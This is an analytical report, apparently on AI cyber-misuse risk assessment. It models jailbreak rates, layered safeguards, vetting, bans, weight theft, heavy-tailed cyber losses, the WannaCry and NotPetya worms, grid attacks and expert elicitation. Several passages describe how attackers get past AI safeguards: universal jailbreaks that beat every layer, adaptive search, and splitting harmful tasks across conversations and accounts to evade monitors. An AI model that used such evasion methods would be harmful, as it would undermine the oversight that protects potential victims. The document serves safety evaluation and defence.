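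By those figures, an OC1 attacker can afford to break Grok 4.5 dozens of times, while an OC2 operation with $10,000 probably can't break the two strongest models. $14,000 is 1.4% of an OC3 group's budget. FAR.AI left out attackers who learn from each refusal and try again, so its result is a minimum standard, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant* explains. AISI's testers are free to adapt, which probably explains much of the difference between the two organizations' results, though AISI's results also predate OpenAI's last fixes.

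OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it rated Critical, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement in one layer of safeguards, but the other 8.5% is not the share of misuse that succeeds, because classifiers and account checks may stop some of those requests and attackers may try again after a refusal.

### What a clean test record can prove

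Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts to get a harmful answer and the safeguards block all of them. If the safeguards have a true failure rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. A developer who wants to show a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore needs the safeguards to block about 30,000 attempts in a row.

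Even if safeguards fail on only 1 in 10,000 tries, they offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Someone who makes 10,000 independent tries has a 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Automated tools can make that many tries cheaply unless the developer limits or bans the account. A single answer may not be enough for an attack, but it shows the attacker which request got past the safeguards.

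Neither calculation holds if the tries are not independent. Suppose the tester's 30,000 prompts come from applying 300 methods to 100 topics each. If each method works on nearly every topic or on none, the tester has in effect run 300 trials, and the upper limit is 1%, not 0.01%. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, but they came from roughly 1,500 combined attacks. With no universal jailbreak among 1,500 attacks, the upper limit on the share of universal attacks is about 0.2%. Even that limit is too low, because the attacks reuse the same building blocks.

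If an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 comes from one rare method that works on every request, most attackers will fail after release until somebody finds the method. Then everyone who learns of it can get past the safeguards. A tester who saw no failures before release could not have distinguished this case from one where failures were scattered at random.

The 63% is too low for an adaptive attacker, who learns from each refusal and so has a better chance on the 10,000th try than on the first. Automated search can also improve attempts in this way. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A fixed set of prompts can't measure this improvement. The hours adaptive testers need to get past the safeguards are a better measure, though the sample is then a handful of people instead of thousands of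 prompts.

Future attackers may also be more capable than those seen so far. dlscience argues in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* that many capable people have had no reason to break safeguards because the models were too weak to be useful to them, and that others may be saving a good method for a more capable model. The argument is theoretical, but it is a reason not to assume that the jailbreaks found in an older system's first year predict those for S.

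### Layers that fail together

Developers rely on several safeguards at once, but they can multiply the safeguards' failure rates only if the failures are independent. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, a classifier blocks 90%, and their failures are independent, 1% get through. If the classifier misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse, 10% get through. Without evidence about the overlap, a developer can claim only that the pair's failure rate is no higher than that of the better safeguard, which is 10% here.

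A tester can measure the overlap between the model's failures and the classifier's by running the classifier on the requests the model failed to refuse. If the model fails to refuse 10% of requests and the classifier misses 60% of those, 6% of the total get through. The universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every request with the safeguards running, which is direct evidence that the overlap can be almost complete.

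The design of the safeguard layers affects how often they miss the same requests. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 uses a quick classifier to flag cyber or biological content and a slower model to judge it. If the slower model checks only what the classifier flags, anything the classifier misses gets past both. Another layer in GPT-5.6 monitors the model's internal activity instead of the text, so it may catch different requests. Identity checks don't depend on a request's wording, so a method that defeats the filters probably won't get around those checks.

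In its system card, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. How much these barriers reduce the risk depends on whether an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each step. If each jailbreak has a 20% chance of being found, an attacker who needs five completes the chain about once in 3,000 tries, while one who can use the same jailbreak for all five steps has a 20% chance.

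### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

A developer could stop more misuse by refusing more requests, but in cybersecurity much of the burden would fall on defenders. A security firm testing a client's network looks for flaws, writes exploits and tries to move from machine to machine, just as a criminal does. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which the developer can't verify from the request alone.

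Anthropic sorts cyber requests for Fable 5 into four classes. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power systems. They also block "high-risk dual use", which includes exploit writing and penetration testing, until the company has better ways of limiting it to known users. "Low-risk dual use", such as finding flaws that other models can already find, is partly allowed. The classifiers are not meant to block benign work, such as fixing known flaws. They don't cover fraud without malware, so they wouldn't necessarily stop the invoice fraud in SaferAI's OC1 scenario.

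The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it is much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that, in Anthropic's early data, classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about security, so security professionals are probably blocked far more often.

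Because attackers are rare, making a classifier stricter blocks many legitimate sessions for each additional malicious one it stops. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 of a million security-related sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest stops 950 malicious sessions and about 50,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 20% stops 40 more malicious sessions and about 150,000 more legitimate ones. Some of the blocked legitimate users would have fixed flaws that attackers later exploit, so the stricter setting could increase total damage.

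Fable 5 also shows why counting jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way to make the model identify software flaws, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. A new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic thinks full protection against jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

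Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, based on four factors: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools has a severity of zero, which fits the "would not have happened without S" test.

### Verified access, bans and monitoring

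Verifying users lets a developer help defenders without giving the same help to everyone. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The general public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking that patches hold, but the safeguards still block requests to steal passwords or exploit other people's systems. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can attack live targets in authorised tests. Since June 2026, individuals using the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts against phishing. Anthropic similarly gives only a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

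Vetting reduces the number of attackers who can reach the strongest help, but it also gives them a reason to steal vetted accounts. To use invented figures again, if a developer approved 5,000 accounts and criminals took over one in a thousand during the year, five groups would have almost unrestricted access. To count vetting toward a lower bound, a developer would need to measure the rate of takeovers and the chance that a malicious applicant gets approved. S has only a public tier, so vetting does not lower its bound.

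Bans work differently because they come after an account has attracted suspicion. OpenAI trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high risk, a milder step that still works if the suspicion is wrong. The value of either measure depends on how soon the developer acts and how soon the attacker returns. A ban after three days can't stop a 15-hour intrusion, but it can stop the next one. If a group planned five attacks and permanently lost access after the first, the ban would prevent S from helping with the other four, but it would prevent almost nothing if the group could buy another account for $20.

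Monitoring across conversations can catch misuse that no single request reveals. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) tested whether detectors catch attackers who split a harmful task into requests that look harmless individually. Attackers easily evaded existing detectors and kept "a considerable advantage". OpenAI has since added automated checks for patterns across conversations to GPT-5.6 and improved how Astra handles context across conversations. A group can also divide its work among accounts, so the developer has to link accounts as well as conversations, for instance through payment details. A test that gives each red-teamer one account would miss this tactic.

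### Weight security as an input

None of these safeguards stops someone who has stolen the model's weights. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for weights, isolated testing environments, and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new standard. By September, the measures included encrypting checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

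These steps should make theft harder, but a risk model must include the probability that they fail. An analyst can estimate the chance of theft at each OC level and then consider what the thief would do with the weights. A state might keep them to itself, in which case only its own attacks would regain the model's full help. If the thief published them, every attacker would regain that help. If, for illustration, there were a 2% chance that someone would steal and publish the weights of S on the day of release, the expected number of extra incidents would rise by 0.16, because publication would lead to 10 extra incidents instead of 2. This increase belongs in the developer's separate estimate for stolen weights.

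### Defending the 20% in the example

The example assumes that the safeguards on S leave 20% of the extra incidents, so the 10 a year above $10 million become 2. The 20% is invented, like the other inputs. It refers to incidents, and the share of attempts that get help could be quite different, because the attackers who gain most from S are probably also the best at getting past its safeguards. One invented breakdown with the right totals is:

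| Attackers | Attempts | Added chance per attempt | Extra incidents without safeguards | Share left | Extra incidents with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | 800 | 0.5 points | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| OC3 and above | 200 | 3 points | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 1 point | 10 | 20% | 2 |

Here S helps with only 10% of attempts (40 by the weaker attackers and 60 by the stronger). A developer who multiplied 10 incidents by that 10% would report one incident instead of two.

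To defend the two shares, the developer would need effort curves from red teams matched to each level in skill, money and time. Each team should have several accounts, attempt whole intrusions on test networks with every safeguard switched on, and be free to adapt. Someone other than the developer should choose and pay the teams. Graders would have to score partial help too, since an attacker may get two useful answers out of ten and find the rest elsewhere.

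The developer would also need evidence of how patient attackers are. Surveys of experts are one source, but records of attackers' behavior may be better. The developer can see how many banned users come back, how long they keep trying, and what criminals pay for stolen accounts and working jailbreaks. The estimate doesn't need a separate correction for attackers who give up on S and use another model, because the 0.2% chance of success without S already includes that model.

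The last measurement is how long jailbreaks keep working. Suppose the safeguards stop everything until a universal jailbreak appears, and every attacker then uses it until the developer fixes it. A 20% share would allow 73 days of exposure a year, for example four jailbreaks that each last about 18 days. Before release, the developer can test how quickly it can fix jailbreaks by giving its response team some that the team hasn't seen. It can check the estimate against its logs afterwards.

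The published evidence makes it plausible that only 5% of the weaker attackers' incidents would remain, if S is as well protected as the two best models FAR.AI tested. The assumption that only 30% would remain for attackers at OC3 and above is harder to believe, because AISI can find universal jailbreaks within hours and expects to find more after each fix. If 60% of those attackers' incidents remained, the total would be 3.8 incidents a year, nearly twice the figure in the example.

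## Estimating the chance that an incident passes the damage threshold

With its safeguards in place, System S causes an expected 2 extra incidents a year that each do more than $10 million of damage. (This figure is invented, like every other input for S.) The claim concerns incidents that do more than $1 billion of damage, so the last quantity in the risk model is the share of incidents above $10 million that also pass $1 billion. It is probably the hardest of the five quantities to estimate, because so few attacks have done that much damage.

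### Why an average does not settle the question

Suppose an analyst knows that incidents above $10 million cost $43 million on average (another invented figure). At most 4.3% of them can then pass $1 billion, since a larger share would by itself push the average above $43 million. The true share could be anything below that. If the share of incidents exceeding a given level of damage halved with every further $23 million, only about one in eight trillion would pass $1 billion. With a heavy tail and the same average, the share could be one in 400, and those incidents would do a quarter of all the damage.

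The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law:

> S(x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here S(x) is the share of incidents larger than x, m is the starting size and a is the tail index. The tail index sets how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. If a is 1, losses above any given size are ten times as common as losses above ten times that size. If a is 0.7, they are five times as common, and if a is 1.3, they are twenty times as common.

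In the example, m is $10 million. If incidents arrive independently at an average of 2 a year, those larger than x arrive at an average of 2 × S(x) a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−2 × S(x)).

| Tail index | Share above $1 billion | Chance of one in the year | Share above $100 billion | Chance of one in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0% | 7.7% | 0.16% | 0.32% |
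| 1.0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 1.3 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.0006% | 0.0013% |

The 1% claim holds only if a is above about 1.15. The share of incidents above the threshold differs 16-fold between the top and bottom rows at $1 billion and 250-fold at $100 billion, because an error in a compounds with every tenfold increase in size. Setting a bound at OpenAI's higher threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars would therefore require much better knowledge of the tail than setting one at $1 billion.

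When a is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, so their average is finite, but the estimate depends heavily on where the analyst puts that ceiling. With a at 0.7, raising the ceiling from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion increases the average from about $400 million to about $810 million per incident, while the chance that S causes a billion-dollar incident rises only from 7.4% to 7.6%. This is a good reason to bound the exceedance probability instead of the expected damage.

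### What loss records show about the tail index

The power law has a basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. The theory shows that losses above a high enough starting size tend to follow one family of curves, whatever the smaller losses look like. For heavy tails, the curve is (1 + (x − m)/μ)^(−a), where μ sets the scale, and the formula above is the case in which μ equals m. The theory also allows light tails and tails with a fixed maximum, so only data can show that cyber losses have a heavy tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains the three types and uses "tail index" for the inverse of a, so that a higher number means more extreme losses. Anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses.

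In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) used losses from 2008 to 2020 collected by Advisen, a company that compiles public reports of cyber events. They got values of a below 1 with the Hill estimator, a standard method that uses only the largest losses. If the incidents S causes had the same tail, the chance that one of them passes $1 billion would be above 2% and the claim would be false.

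The value may not carry over. Advisen's data held 132,126 events, but Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 because the rest lacked a loss figure or basic facts about the company. Large losses are probably more likely to become public, through court cases and company accounts, and a sample that misses smaller losses would make the tail look heavier than it is.

The analysis may also be biased in the opposite direction, because the study adds up losses by company and year, whereas the claim about S concerns total losses across every victim of one attack. The 400 companies in the invented payroll attack would appear in such data as 400 losses averaging $2 million, and the $1.6 billion incident would not appear. We can't tell from these data which bias is larger.

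Researchers also disagree about whether losses are growing. Malavasi and colleagues found that both the mean and the median loss rose over the period they studied, while two earlier studies they cite found a decline. If losses are rising, a forecast would start above the historical average. There is also no single agreed way to estimate the value of a, and *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) cites a review of more than a hundred methods.

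Even with unbiased data, a precise estimate of a would require many losses. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 100 losses and an estimate of 1, the 95% interval for a is 0.8 to 1.2, so the chance of a billion-dollar incident from S could be anywhere from 0.8% to 4.9%. If the true value of a were 1.3, an analyst would need nearly 300 independent losses above $10 million to rule out values below 1.15.

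### WannaCry and NotPetya

The alternative to fitting a curve through smaller losses is to look at the few incidents that passed $1 billion. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, examines two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya. Both were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and both appeared in 2017, soon after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers built WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Russian hackers built NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data.

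Halstead and Righetti put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, with a range of $3 billion to $10 billion. They rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and compared those firms' customers with similar companies. The customers had lost about $7.3 billion of revenue. The total of $9.1 billion could be too high, because rival firms may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out companies in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. Including those companies raises the total to about $17 billion. A separate calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of national income, gives $2.6 billion.

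The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. Halstead and Righetti's best guess is that it caused about $1 billion in damage, with a range up to $4 billion. For the top of the range, they assume that each of 230,000 infections cost about $17,000, the same as a NotPetya infection. Their best guess starts from the cost to England's National Health Service, which one study put at £5.9 million and the health department put at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide total range from $1 billion to $68 billion, depending on which figure is used and how it is scaled up.

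Figures for older worms conflict even more. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and a later catalogue lists $65 billion. The damage from the Melissa worm is given as over $1 billion in one source but more than $80 million in its creator's plea agreement. Many early figures came from consultancies that did not publish their methods and gained publicity from large numbers. The remaining differences come from choices like those in the claim about S, such as whether to count losses to the victims' customers.

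Under that claim's definition, NotPetya exceeds the $1 billion threshold on all of these estimates. The best estimate for WannaCry is at the threshold, so whether the record contains one such worm or two depends on a guess about hospital costs.

### How little a few events can prove

If exactly one incident of some kind has happened in 20 years, the simplest estimate of its rate is 0.05 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.0013 to 0.28. A rate at the bottom of that interval would give only a 2.5% chance of any incident in 20 years, and a rate at the top would give only a 2.5% chance of one or none. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 200, and there is no strong reason to reject either from the record alone.

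Like a clean test of safeguards, a run of years without an incident gives only a loose upper bound on the rate. After n such years, an analyst can rule out only rates above about 3/n. Twenty years without an incident rule out only rates above 0.15 a year, or about one incident every seven years. Ruling out rates above 0.01 a year would take 300 years without an incident.

Halstead and Righetti count both 2017 attacks and estimate that worms doing at least $1 billion of damage have occurred at a rate of about 13% a year since 2009. The 95% interval around two events in 16 years runs from about 0.015 to 0.45 a year. The two attacks constrain the tail index, a, even less. If the starting size is $1 billion and the losses were exactly $1 billion and $10 billion, the best estimate of a is 0.87, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.4, which is consistent with almost any answer to the question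 about S.

A longer record would not necessarily help. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that reached thousands to tens of millions of computers, until better security made this much harder. Including those years would raise the rate, but the conditions that allowed such worms had gone by 2009. AI could bring back some of those conditions by supplying a powerful exploit that spreads without any action by the user, which Halstead and Righetti consider the main thing missing. The past rate does not reflect that change, so they also surveyed experts.

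The record is better evidence about severity than about frequency, because it includes attacks by anyone with any tool, while the claim concerns only incidents that would not have happened without S. But it shows that a single attack can do $10 billion of damage, so an analyst can't reasonably set the maximum damage below that.

### Why cybercrime totals do not help much

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates of annual damage, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That total includes about $200 billion for businesses, scaled up from a British survey, about $200 billion for individuals, scaled up from an American survey, and $100 billion for spending on defence. Surveys include victims who never report a crime,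 but scaling the results by national income assumes that losses are the same share of income in the rest of the world as in these two rich countries.

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differences in what people count. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), published by the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, reports that losses in complaints to the FBI came to more than $16 billion in 2024, and that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance put worldwide losses to scams at over $442 billion. The highest figure is a forecast of $10.5 trillion for 2025 by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. The firm says in Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) that it has been "compounding upward" from $3 trillion in 2015, so the forecast is closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

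Even a perfect total would have two drawbacks for the claim about S. Lukosiute and colleagues leave out indirect costs, such as interrupted business and deaths, and indirect costs made up most of the damage from NotPetya. The total also combines millions of small frauds with a few disasters, so it is another form of average. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% rise would add $1 billion a year, and conclude that nobody could detect such increases directly. With a tail index of 1.3, the 2 extra incidents from S would add an expected $87 million a year, which is less than 0.02% of the total.

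The totals show how much harm the claim leaves out. The 1% bound could still hold if AI raised the yearly total by 20% through many small crimes, which would add about $100 billion a year, ten times the cost of NotPetya.

### Shared software and shared suppliers

Large cyber losses come mainly from many victims failing together. Imagine 1,000 companies that each have a 1% chance of losing $2 million in a year. If they fail independently, they lose about $20 million in total and almost never more than $50 million. If they all depend on one supplier, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing, the average is still $20 million, but there is a 1% chance of losing $2 billion. (These figures are invented too.)

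In NotPetya, both software and supply chains created such a link. The worm entered the shipping company Maersk through a Ukrainian accounting program on a single computer in its Ukrainian office, and it nearly wiped all of the company's data. One backup copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. Uninfected customers then lost four times as much as the eight infected firms.

Both attacks could have been much worse. A researcher found a kill switch in WannaCry after seven hours and used it to stop most of the damage. If infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours and no computer had been patched, eight more hours would have brought 24 million infections and $210 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti think this simple projection is too high because defenders would have disconnected their networks. A company may also have to stop work once a tenth of its computers fail,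 so further infections add less damage.

In 2019 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published three scenarios in which ransomware spreads by email to between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and does $85 billion to $193 billion of damage, nearly a third of it to businesses that aren't infected. Lloyd's describes the scenarios as unlikely but plausible, which is too vague for a 1% bound. The prices insurers charge might reveal more about how likely they think such losses are. Halstead and Righetti use the scenarios as a comparison and conclude that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion of damage. For a worm today, they use a range of $10 billion to roughly $150 billion, because newer software can detect unusual behaviour even when it has never seen the exploit.

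A single power law fitted to ransomware attacks on individual companies describes how much one company can lose, but a worm or a compromised supplier can harm many companies at once. It is safer to estimate the two kinds of incident separately. In an invented example, 1.9 of the 2 incidents from S hit single victims, and one in a thousand of those passes $1 billion. The other 0.1 hit shared software or suppliers, and 18% of those pass. The expected number of billion-dollar incidents is then 0.0019 + 0.018, or about 0.02, the same as with a tail index of 1. The second group makes up one in twenty incidents but about nine-tenths of the expected billion-dollar incidents, so the analyst should put most of the effort into estimating it, even though it has fewer past cases.

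### What a $100 billion attack on the power grid would take

The electricity grid is the usual example of a shared service whose failure would be catastrophic. It also shows why an analyst shouldn't extend a power law indefinitely. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. By his estimate, this is four orders of magnitude beyond any cyberattack on a grid so far.

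A rough calculation supports that comparison. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) reports that Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. If "several" means six, the attack caused about 1.2 million person-hours without power. A week without power for 100 million people would be 16.8 billion person-hours, about 14,000 times as many. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) reports that there has been no large-scale breach of the US grid, though a senior energy official told him that the threat was growing.

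Van der Merwe considers two ways to cause such a blackout, which are physically damaging critical equipment and setting off a chain of failures and then preventing recovery. Both would require attackers to coordinate many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, not just one narrow technical skill that AI might suddenly supply. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but outside a war the prospect of retaliation strongly discourages them. He therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and that an AI system capable of helping less skilled attackers cause it would probably pose worse dangers in other areas.

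Other studies of the grid reach conflicting conclusions. Carnegie Mellon University researchers asked 18 specialists about four types of attack, and the specialists disagreed widely about both likelihood and impact. One type uses hijacked household devices to cause a jump in electricity demand. The original analysis suggested that a 2% jump could cause a blackout, but later work found no effect at 1% and very little at 10%. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) considers a large attack extremely difficult and argues from past blackouts that widespread unrest would be unlikely to follow.

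Insurers have been more willing to estimate this probability. In 2015 Lloyd's described an attack that would black out 93 million people in 15 states and Washington. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's gave the event a return period of 200 years, or about a 0.5% chance each year, and expected that insured losses could reach $71 billion or more. Insurance Journal reports total economic losses of as much as $1 trillion. That is ten times van der Merwe's figure for a similar number of people, so the loss estimate depends heavily on the assumed length and cost of the outage.

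At a threshold of $1 billion, the grid looks much more dangerous. *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022) describes a blackout in the United States and Canada that left about 50 million people without power for two days and cost the American economy about $6 billion, or $60 per person per day. Van der Merwe's scenario comes to about $143 per person per day. In Murray and colleagues' multi-state sabotage scenario, about a million customers lose power. If each customer represents 2.5 people on average, damage at these rates would pass $1 billion after three to seven days. The attackers in that scenario try to keep the damage below the level that would make retaliation certain. This could make losses of a few billion dollars more likely than a power law would predict, and losses of $100 billion less likely.

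Van der Merwe likewise finds $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" than $100 billion ones, so the difficulty of the largest attack is only slightly reassuring for the claim about S.

### Deaths and injuries

A cyberattack can kill people by delaying treatment or cutting off essentials such as power or clean water. Some past attacks could have caused such deaths. NotPetya encrypted almost every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every Windows computer in an American hospital network. But the National Health Service figures for WannaCry measure financial cost, not deaths, and we can't use the number of infected computers to estimate how many patients died.

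To link deaths to an attack, investigators can examine individual cases or compare death rates. Individual cases raise the problem, mentioned earlier, of telling which patients would have survived without the attack. Death rates avoid it but vary a good deal by chance. Imagine a hospital with 20 deaths in a normal week that loses its computers for two weeks. It would expect about 40 deaths, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 12. Six extra deaths caused by the attack would be invisible. Across 20 such attacks, researchers could probably detect the 120 extra deaths, but they would have learned about the average attack and not about the chance that one attack kills more than 50 people. (All of these numbers are invented.)

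Blackouts provide indirect evidence. The North American blackout that cost $6 billion killed 11 people, according to *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures*, so its cost was six times a $1 billion threshold while its death toll was well below California's threshold of 50. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of people affected and the length of the outage, about 65 million people would have to lose power for a week for 50 to die. Deaths would probably rise faster than that in a long outage, as backup generators ran out of fuel and water supplies failed. The Lloyd's blackout scenario includes a rise in mortality for similar reasons. A heatwave or cold spell could also cause many deaths in an outage that would normally kill very few people.

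A hospital attack can kill many people while causing relatively little financial damage, as in the earlier hypothetical case with 60 deaths and $200 million of damage. An analyst therefore can't convert a dollar bound into a casualty bound by assuming a fixed number of deaths per billion dollars. Loss databases like Advisen's contain thousands of dollar figures, but they don't help estimate a tail index for deaths. Even if a developer could establish that no cyberattack had killed more than 50 people in the past 20 years, this would rule out only rates of such attacks above 0.15 a year.

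The remaining option is to estimate the damage from scenarios. For hospitals, an analyst would have to estimate how many share a supplier, how long they could be without it, how many of their patients need urgent treatment, and how much the delay raises each patient's risk of dying. The resulting death estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For thresholds that also count serious injuries, as California's does, the analyst would also have to estimate how many people survive with lasting harm.

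## Using expert judgement where data are missing

Analysts can test S, attack its safeguards and study records of past losses, but they can't measure how many people would want to misuse S. In the example, 200 groups would each make 5 attempts during the year, but both numbers are invented, like the other inputs for S. A real developer would have to rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate these numbers and how long attackers would keep trying after a refusal.

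Willingness to cause a disaster is especially hard to estimate from past behaviour, because most people who might like to cause one have never been able to. If a hobbyist released no destructive worm last year, we can't tell whether they were unwilling or unable. The best evidence comes from periods when attacks were easy, such as the years of frequent worms around 2000. But the people AI would help today may have different motives and face a greater risk of arrest.

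### Asking experts well

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from experts. It starts with a question that every expert will read the same way. "How many criminals would misuse S?" leaves each expert to decide who is a criminal, what misuse means and whether S refuses. A better question is "How many groups will use S in at least one attack in the 12 months after release, if S refuses nothing and the developer bans nobody?" Testing the wording helps. For their study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti twice had a few people answer draft questions, then rewrote the questions based on how people had understood them.

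Each expert then answers in private, because people in a meeting may defer to whoever speaks first or is most senior. The expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow. The expert also states how likely the true value is to fall inside the range, since "plausible" may mean 80% to one person and 95% to another.

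Next, the experts see one another's answers and reasons. They can share evidence and discover that they have read a question differently, but they don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private answer. In the Delphi method the exchange is anonymous, which limits the pressure to conform, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. For its ransomware estimates, SaferAI used IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a method in which experts discuss their answers openly. The estimates covered one scenario, took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

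Finally, the analyst has to combine the answers. Suppose three experts estimate that 50, 150 and 400 groups would attack with S (these estimates are invented). The mean is 200, as in the example. The median is 150, and using it would lower the extra incidents before safeguards from 10 a year to 7.5. The mean is the right average for calculating the expected number of incidents, but two-thirds of the sum used to calculate it comes from the expert who said 400, so the result depends heavily on whether that expert's judgement is reliable.

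### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Experts can be poor judges of how much they know. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 elicitations from 2006 to March 2015 were statistically accurate.

Roger Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, tests experts by mixing the real questions with questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. A study of Asian carp in Lake Erie used the usual format, in which an expert gives three values for each question. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 5% chance of exceeding the high value, and an equal chance of falling above or below the middle value. Over 20 test questions, an accurate expert should find about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values,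 nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it as the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are accurate, so a low score means that an accurate expert would rarely do this badly by chance. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores 0.83, while one whose counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006, because eight answers fell outside ranges that should have missed about two.

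A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving ranges too wide to be wrong. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method combines the two scores to set each expert's weight. The usual way is to multiply them. The first expert's answers would then count about 70 times as much as the second's, even if the second expert's information score were twice as high.

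*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 elicitations. That comparison favours performance weighting because it scored the combined answers on the same questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. Various researchers have tried to do this since the data became public in 2008, according to *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013). In the carp study, the weighted answer did somewhat worse on the questions held back but still beat equal weights. Researchers can rarely check the answers to the real questions, because the truth seldom becomes known. Much of the published support for performance weighting also comes from Cooke and his collaborators.

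*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 application of the method to information security. Good test questions for S are hard to find. An organiser could ask how many companies ransomware gangs named online last quarter, but an expert who gets this right may know nothing about who would shut down a power grid. Such questions can identify experts who give honest ranges, but not those who best understand attackers with no precedent. A developer should therefore also publish the result with all experts weighted equally.

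### A survey about computer worms

Halstead and Righetti's worm study is one of the few attempts to put numbers on willingness. They ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. They invited 33 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people who had scored highly in forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters responded in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters responded to a second wave in December and January.

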